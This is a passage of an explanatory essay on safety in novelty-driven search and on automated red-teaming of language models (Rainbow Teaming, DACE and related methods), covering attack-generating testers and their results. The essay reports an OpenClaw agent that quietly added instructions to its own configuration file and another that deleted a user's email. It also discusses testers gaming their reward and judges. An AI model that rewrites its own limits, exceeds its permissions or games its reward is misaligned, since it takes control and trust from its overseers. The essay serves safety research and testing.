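The game maps give some idea of how often this can happen. In the minimal criteria runs, unplayable maps scored zero and had no offspring once playable ones existed, so nearly every map in the final generation had a playable parent. Even so, about 22% of the small maps and 68% of the large ones were unplayable. Each change altered 5% to 20% of the tiles. Lehman suggests adjusting the changes so that safe parents are more likely to have safe offspring. Smaller changes would probably help, but they would make each new candidate less novel.

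A search can avoid an unsafe trial only if something identifies it as unsafe beforehand. Lehman lists three possible sources of this knowledge: an accurate model of the world that recognizes catastrophes, labeled examples of everything that can go wrong, or an overseer who blocks dangerous actions while the system learns. All three depend on people who know the danger or can recognize it in time.

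### Checking where a step will end

Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, used a learned model to screen candidates. A simulated six-legged robot had to build up a collection of gaits for walking in every direction without leaving a safe area. Their program repeats these steps:

1. Generate new gaits, and use a group of neural networks to predict where each would take the robot from its current position.
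2. Discard the gaits that break a safety rule.
3. Try the most novel of the remaining gaits.
4. If the robot leaves the safe area anyway, stop exploring and use the already tested gait that should do most to bring it back.

The safety of a position *s* is

ε(*s*) = (*d* − β)/(*d*ₘₐₓ − β)

where *d* is the distance to the nearest danger, *d*ₘₐₓ is the largest such distance encountered, and β is an optional margin. The most basic rule requires ε to be above zero at the predicted end of the step. The main experiment used a stricter rule, under which the robot must also head roughly toward safety. If θ is the angle between its predicted movement and the safest direction, then cos θ must be at least ε(1 − ε). Suppose the safe area is a circle with a radius of 2 meters, β is zero and the robot is half a meter from the edge. Then ε is 0.25, and the robot may head up to 79° away from the center line.

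The researchers allowed 10,000 trials per run and returned the robot to the start if it went more than 50 centimeters outside the safe area.

| Search | Steps outside the safe area per run | Returns to the start per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quality diversity | 908 | 54 |
| With a learned model but no filter | 1,039.5 | 114 |
| With a learned model and the filter | 1.0 | 0 |

The filtered search also covered slightly more kinds of gait than the unfiltered search with the same model. The number of steps outside averaged 1.0 per run with a standard deviation of 2.8, which implies that nearly all of them came from a single run. So the filter made accidents very rare but didn't rule them out.

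Variety among the candidates also helped to keep the robot safe. When Lim and colleagues generated gaits for one particular goal, such as gaits whose outcomes the networks predicted with the least uncertainty, the robot learned fewer gaits and had to recover more often than when it chose from a general mixture. They suggest that the specialized gaits were too similar. A robot near an edge needs a step in a particular direction, and a varied pool is more likely to contain one.

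In harder tests, the robot learned in a room with up to 15 columns. The filtered search did about as well as an unfiltered search in which the robot was returned to the start after every collision.

These results depend on the researchers giving the program a map of the dangers, and obstacles were the only danger they considered. A gait that wore out a leg joint would have counted as safe if it ended in the middle of the safe area. The rules also apply to where a gait ends rather than the route it takes. *Guided Safe Shooting* (2022) takes a related approach, using MAP-Elites in reinforcement learning with a learned model and safety constraints.

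### Discovery without a single accident

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark called selective discovery, which measures whether a search can find what people want without ever testing anything catastrophic. In its simpler version, novelty search has to find as many new behaviors as possible without testing any that hit a wall.

Lim and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, although they designed it for a different purpose. The run with several steps outside the safe area would fail the benchmark's strict condition, however good its average was. Ecoffet and colleagues also ask what it would take to guarantee safety at a given level of confidence. By the 3/*n* rule used for safety tests, a tester would need about 300 runs without an accident to be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 100 has an accident. At 10,000 trials per run, that is three million trials, which is feasible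 in simulation but not on a real robot.

The more difficult version uses the Innovation Engine, the program that bred prize-winning pictures in many categories. The search must produce excellent pictures in every category on a wanted list without ever producing a high-scoring picture in a category on a forbidden list. The designer controls the search mainly by choosing which categories supply the parents. This resembles searching for useful drugs without discovering new poisons, where the discovery itself can be dangerous.

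Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using relationships in meaning between categories to decide what to avoid. If pictures of wolves are forbidden, it seems sensible not to breed from pictures of dogs. But Stanley's car on Picbreeder descended from an alien face, and nobody would have listed faces as dangerously close to cars. Similarity of meaning may therefore be a poor guide to what something can become after a few changes.

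### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues call the conflict between speed, novelty and safety an "Impossible Triangle". They say that a system can't maximize all three at once, but they also make a different claim, that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third".

They assert both claims without deriving them or measuring the three quantities. Their example is the growth of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted a user's email. OpenClaw reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days, and its public collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in that collection. This fits the idea that growth can outpace security, but they don't compare it with a collection that grew more slowly, and the number of skills doesn't show how novel they were.

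The walking robot is a counterexample to the stronger claim. Adding the filter cut the average number of steps outside the safe area from about 1,040 to one and slightly increased the variety of gaits, with the same number of trials. Sheth and colleagues could reply that a robot filling a limited collection of gaits isn't fully open-ended. But they attribute the conflict to the core properties of open-ended exploration, and showing that it can't be avoided in fully open-ended systems would take evidence from those systems.

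The weaker claim is probably true, but it isn't much use to a designer. Once a search is as fast, novel and safe as its design allows, it can improve on one of these only by giving up some of another. Most real searches are probably well short of that point, and a rule that stops them wasting trials can improve all three.

A rule is more likely to keep a search from finding something useful when the search has to pass through forbidden results to get there. For example, when the program combined parent maps to make large game maps, most runs that gave broken maps no reward never found a playable one, while breeding the broken maps separately led to playable ones in every run. Sheth and colleagues argue that developers should decide openly how much freedom to allow for each use, with more in art and games than in drug discovery or medical diagnosis.

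### Harms nobody named

The test for game maps, like a rule against breaking vases, covers only the problems its author thought of. It doesn't check, for instance, whether one player starts next to all the resources.

This gap matters more when the search rewards novelty. With an ordinary objective, a system has no reason to cause unforeseen damage unless the damage raises its score. Under the minimal criteria formula, a new kind of damage that meets the criteria gets the same reward as an equally unusual harmless behavior. The reward shrinks as similar cases accumulate in the archive, but by then the damage has happened several times.

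Sheth and colleagues suggest allowing only candidates that are close to behavior already known to be safe. The designer then doesn't have to list everything that could go wrong. But the protection depends on how the designer measures closeness. If the measure uses only a robot's final position, a robot that knocks over a bookcase on its way to a familiar spot still counts as close.

The limit can also move over time. Suppose a candidate may differ from some approved behavior by at most one unit. If the list of approved behaviors never grows, the search eventually runs out of new things to try. If every successful candidate joins the list, the tenth in a chain can be ten units from where the search began, even though no step exceeded one unit. Sheth and colleagues also propose budgets for how complex or novel each product may be compared with the last. Such a budget gives reviewers time to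 notice its direction, but doesn't control where the search ends up.

### People choosing the parents

People can reject a candidate for a reason nobody wrote down. *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration* (Woolley and Stanley, 2014) combined human choice with novelty search in the familiar maze. A user saw the paths of 12 robots and picked the promising ones. The program could then breed them normally, run a short novelty search from them, or optimize them for closeness to the goal. Six people who knew the field each evolved five successful robots on each map.

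| Search on the hard map | Average number of robots tested |
|---|---|
| Human choice with novelty search | 7,481 |
| Human choice without novelty search | 24,447 |
| Automatic reward for following the correct route | 26,954 |
| Novelty search alone | 33,320 |

The users could see the whole maze, which gave them an advantage. But an automatic search rewarded for following the correct route had much of the same information and still needed over three times as many robots. Woolley and Stanley think people also notice signs that are hard to put into a formula, such as unnecessary loops in a robot's path. The users' robots also had simpler networks, averaging 0.5 hidden nodes compared with 3.3 for novelty search alone.

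Novelty search saved the users a lot of work. On the hard map, they made an average of 32 choices with it and about 1,180 without it.

Asking people for so few choices limits how much safety those choices can provide. The program tested 7,481 robots for 32 choices, or about 234 robots per choice, most of them in the background. Users chose which robots would have offspring only after the tests. With real machines, a person choosing parents this way could stop a harmful behavior from spreading but couldn't prevent it from happening the first time. The study measured efficiency, not safety, so it doesn't show how many harmful candidates people would notice.

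People also get tired of guiding a search, and Woolley and Stanley cite an estimate that a typical session of human-guided evolution lasts only 10 to 20 generations. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model on people's preferences and letting it make most of the choices. Lehman describes a related method in which a person blocks unsafe actions just before they happen, and a model learns from those decisions to block similar ones. This could prevent harmful trials, but the model may fail to recognize dangers unlike any the person blocked.

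### Changing the limits as the search goes on

Designers can add a rule whenever they discover a new harm, but they need the harm to first occur where it does little damage, which is the point of releasing a system in stages. Ecoffet and colleagues propose training in a rough simulation and then testing in a more accurate one that stands in for the real world. They propose this as a cheap way to study how well behavior transfers, but it could also serve as a safety stage. If a robot that walks well in the first simulation breaks its leg in the second, the designers can write a rule before they build anything. They would still miss any danger that neither simulation includes.

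Sheth and colleagues argue that the limits must keep changing after release, because a rule that suits a system today may fail once the system gains new abilities. They propose having simple monitors check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable monitors or to people. The monitors would also have to learn as the system changes.

It matters who can change the limits. Sheth and colleagues describe a report of an OpenClaw agent that set up a nightly task to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behavior only two weeks later. Some OpenClaw add-ons explicitly let agents change their own settings without asking the user. An agent can't loosen its own limits this way if they are in a file it can't write to and a person has to approve each change.

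Lehman suggests that a system in an unfamiliar situation should ask a person for guidance or hand control to a policy already known to be safe. A novelty score could help detect such situations, since testers know least about the candidates that are least like anything in the archive. Lim and colleagues used a similar approach in the room with columns, where their program had several networks predict the result of each gait and favored gaits on which the predictions agreed. The researchers think that favoring novelty there might have improved the collection slightly but made the robot less safe.

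## Can rewards for novelty make safety testing better?

A novelty reward may help oversight if it goes to the program that tests an AI system. Overseers need to predict how the system people rely on will behave, but not how its tester will, and a test that surprises the developers is more useful to them than one they would have written anyway.

Developers look for unsafe behavior in language models by red teaming, or writing requests meant to draw out replies the model shouldn't give. Writing these by hand is slow, so developers often train a second language model to do it, rewarding it for each request that gets a bad reply.

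### A tester that repeats itself

A tester rewarded only for success has no reason to look for another kind of failure after finding the first. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) lists nine sample requests from a tester trained this way, and seven of them are the same question. A developer who looked only at such a tester's success rate could easily think the testing was thorough when it had found only one weakness.

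Hong and colleagues added novelty to the tester's reward:

*R*(*y*) − β*D* − λ ln π(*x*) + *B*₁(*x*) + *B*₂(*x*)

*R*(*y*) is a classifier's toxicity score for the reply *y* to the request *x*. *D* measures how far the tester has moved from the ordinary language model it started as. The third term is an entropy bonus, where π(*x*) is the probability the tester gave to its own request. The novelty terms are *B*₁, which falls as the request shares more word sequences with earlier requests, and *B*₂, which falls as its embedding gets closer to theirs. Rewording an old request therefore earns little from *B*₂. When the requests had to look like real instructions, the researchers also penalized gibberish.

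The tester was a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters. Against a model that continued film reviews, it succeeded about as often as a tester without the novelty terms, but its requests were much more varied. Against two models that follow instructions, it also succeeded more often.

Raising the ordinary tester's temperature from 0.7 to 2 increased variety, but far less than the novelty terms did. The entropy bonus alone added little. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to memory, because a tester that is only more random has no record of what it has already tried.

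They then tested a Llama 2 chat model from Meta. Meta had reported that it gave no toxic replies to a standard set of prompts. The tester found 196 requests whose replies the classifier labeled toxic. I doubt that number, because the four replies printed as the main examples are all polite. The classifier gave one of them a 94% chance of being toxic, although its only fault is the mistaken claim that the user is a language model and so can't become a doctor. At least some of the 196 are therefore classifier errors.

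The same doubt applies to a comparison with people. Sixteen volunteers wrote 100 requests, and none got a reply that the classifier rated above 50%. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that automatic testing is strong, but the volunteers may just have been worse at confusing the classifier.

### Filling a grid of risks

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used MAP-Elites, the grid-filling algorithm, instead of a novelty score. Their grid crossed ten categories of risk with ten styles of request, and each of its 100 cells could hold one request. At each step, the program took a stored request and picked another cell, favoring cells whose requests were less effective at drawing unsafe answers. A language model rewrote the request to fit that cell. If the new request was too similar to the original, the program discarded it. Otherwise, the model under test answered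 it, and a judge compared the answer with the one produced by the cell's current request. The program kept the request that drew the less safe answer.

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored requests worked against two Llama models and 98% against two others. A version that wrote each request from scratch, instead of starting from stored ones, did worse.

The similarity check kept the tests varied. Without it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but shared wording, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the program put nearly the same request into many cells. A full grid with a high success rate can therefore contain few different tests.

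Samvelyan and colleagues also used the requests to make a model safer. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2, trained the model to refuse the requests from 12 of the runs, and tested it on the 300 requests from the other three. The success rate on those 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model reached a success rate of 39%. The 300 requests came from searches against the old model, so they resembled the ones used in training, while the new search looked for requests that still worked.

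The retraining barely changed the model's helpfulness score, which went from 0.518 to 0.513. That score doesn't directly measure how often the model refused harmless requests.

Saved tests don't carry over well between models, either. Requests found against Llama 2 worked on Mistral 64% of the time, but those found against Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. A later method, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps every sufficiently successful and distinct request in a cell instead of only the best one, so developers can better tell whether the cell contains an isolated failure or many related ones.

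### Training the tester and the defender together

Several newer systems begin repairing the model before a search finishes. They alternate between training the tester and training the model under test, called the defender, so that each adapts to the other.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, started a tester, a defender and an evaluator from the same Qwen3 model and updated them in turn. The tester earns points for getting bad replies from the defender and from several other models, plus a bonus if its request keeps the meaning of the original one. It loses points for similarity to earlier successful requests, in wording and in meaning. The penalty for each kind of similarity *x* is proportional to

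e^(*kx*) − 1, with *k* = ln(11/6)

which gives 0.35 when *x* is 0.5 and 0.83 when *x* is 1, so a close copy costs more than twice as much as a half-similar request.

The defender earns −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a reply that is both safe and helpful. After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the 14-billion-parameter defender had fallen from 13.9% to 4.4% on one benchmark and from 31.5% to 4.6% on another. The defender's scores for reasoning and following instructions hardly changed. Tan and colleagues don't report how often it refused harmless requests, so the reward's effect on wrongful refusals is unknown.

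The experiments compared testers trained with and without the similarity penalty, and with and without a defender that learns. They measured variety as one minus the average similarity.

| Tester's training | Variety | Success against a weak model | Success against a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning defender and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Learning defender only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
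| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The learning defender increased variety much more than the penalty did. Even without the penalty, it discourages repetition, because a request stops earning rewards once the defender has learned to handle it. The tester with neither a learning defender nor a penalty looks best against the weak model but is nearly useless against the stronger one. The comparison covers only the testers, so it doesn't show whether the penalty made the defender any safer.

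### Rewarding rare kinds of attack

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, object that a tester can satisfy a similarity penalty by changing its wording while its strategy stays the same. They defined a grid of 12 risk categories and 10 styles, and made the tester state which of the 120 cells each request belongs to. The diversity reward depends on how evenly the archive of successful requests covers the grid:

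max(0, entropy gained by adding this request / most entropy any single request could add)

Suppose a grid has three cells that hold six, three and one requests. A new request in the emptiest cell earns 1, one in the middle cell earns 0.19, and one in the fullest cell earns 0 because it would make the archive less even. The program halves the reward if the request doesn't get a bad reply.

The tester also writes harmless requests that look suspicious, and it succeeds if the defender refuses them. The defender loses reward for such refusals, so it can't become safe just by refusing more. A second mechanism replays old attacks that may still work, so that the defender doesn't forget how to handle them.

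Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama 3.1 model. Their main comparison was with MAGIC, an earlier system with neither a diversity reward nor a replay of old attacks. Late in training, DACE's tester was using 88% of the cells and MAGIC's 46%. Here are the results for the smaller Qwen model, with parts of DACE removed:

| Defender | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered | Cells covered at the end |
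|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 94.0% | – |
| MAGIC | 19.8% | 94.5% | – |
| DACE without the diversity reward | 15.0% | 92.4% | 34.7% |
| DACE without the replay | 16.0% | 90.0% | 99.1% |
| Full DACE | 6.8% | 94.0% | 100% |

(The coverage in this table is for the archive, so it isn't comparable with the 88% and 46%.)

The diversity reward more than halved the share of successful attacks. The version without it ran only once, but three runs of the full system ranged from 6.2% to 7.6%, so the eight-point gap is probably not due to chance. Giving MAGIC's tester the grid without the reward barely changed the share of successful attacks (19.3%), which suggests that its categories alone didn't cause the drop.

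The evidence on wrongful refusals is much weaker. Of the benchmark's 250 harmless requests, the full system refused 15 and the version without the diversity reward refused 19. The version without the reward did very slightly better on another set of harmless requests. I'd conclude only that the diversity reward didn't make the defender noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Another problem is that the same judge supplied both the training rewards and the attack success scores. Under two judges not used in training, the attack success rate against full DACE was 25.7% instead of 6.8%. The rate against MAGIC was 46.7% under one of these judges but 26.2% under the other, almost the same as DACE's on this benchmark. DACE still beat MAGIC in 22 of 24 comparisons across benchmarks, models and the two new judges. However, Yu and colleagues re-scored only the full version of DACE, so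 the direct evidence for the diversity reward still depends on the training judge's scores.

A tester rewarded according to the cell it names can cheat by naming a rare cell and writing a common kind of request. To check for this, Yu and colleagues had a separate classifier label 4,000 requests at each of three points in training. Its labels matched the tester's for 94–96% of them, and the mislabeled requests earned no more diversity reward than the others. They deliberately kept this check out of the reward because the tester would otherwise have learned to fool the classifier.

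Making a tester better also makes it more effective at attacking models. When used in one automatic search program, DACE's trained tester succeeded on 15.0% of harmful requests against Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.9% against GPT-5.5, compared with 6.9% and 10.0% for an untrained tester. The team released the defender but withheld the tester.

### The aircraft brake and its simulator

Software engineers had a similar idea long before language models. Feldt (1998) evolved 80 programs to control the brake that stops a landing aircraft, aiming for versions that fail in different situations, and ran each on 10,000 test cases. If three programs each fail independently on 1% of cases, a majority vote fails on about 0.03%. If they all fail on the same cases, the vote is no better than a single program. Feldt varied the settings of the evolutionary algorithm, without a novelty reward, and the programs differed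 to some extent in where they failed.

An experiment with such brakes in 1997 had produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious. The fitness function rewarded low stress on the aircraft. Some of the evolved controllers braked so hard that the force was too large a number for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

The search was useless for designing a brake but had found a real fault in the simulator. This led Feldt to propose using evolution to find bugs, an early contribution to what is now called search-based software testing. In that field, a program evolves test inputs, keeping those that come closest to making the software fail or that reach code no earlier test has run. Selecting inputs because they reach new code works much like rewarding novelty.

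The brake also shows why results from automatic testers need checking. A search can find faults in anything that affects its score, including the simulator or the judge. The tester that got polite replies marked as toxic did much the same as the brake. Samvelyan and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they searched for requests that produce dangerous code. The automatic judge counted every stored request as a success, but human experts agreed on only 80–94%, depending on the model. Unusual prompts also misled the scoring model in the MAP-Elites search from *AI Finds A Way*, so a novelty reward probably makes such errors more common. People could estimate how many of the reported failures are real by reading a random sample.

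### What a full grid leaves out

People choose the categories, so a full grid shows only that the tester has found something in each category they chose. Yu and colleagues took DACE's 12 risks from a longer published list, leaving out two, including abuse of code interpreters, so filling all 120 cells gives no assurance about that kind of abuse. The tester may still write requests that fit no cell, and the defender trains on them, but they earn no diversity reward.

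The grid also covers only single messages. When Yu and colleagues used attacks that spanned a whole conversation, with ten attempts for each harmful goal, at least one attempt succeeded against the defender for 79.1% of the goals, compared with 94.9% for the original model. Some of what the defender had learned carried over to conversations, but it failed far more often than the single-message results suggested.

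Developers also can't tell from a long list of failures how many remain. The 3/*n* rule for clean trials and the methods for forecasting rare outputs from a small sample both need test questions that resemble those in real use. A tester that seeks novelty picks questions because they are unusual and cause failures. If it fills 100 cells with successful requests, developers know that at least 100 requests cause failures, but not how often users will send anything like them.

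Developers could estimate how many failures a tester misses by training known failures into a copy of the model and counting how many the tester finds. If the tester finds 45 out of 50, it probably finds most failures of those kinds. The estimate doesn't cover kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.
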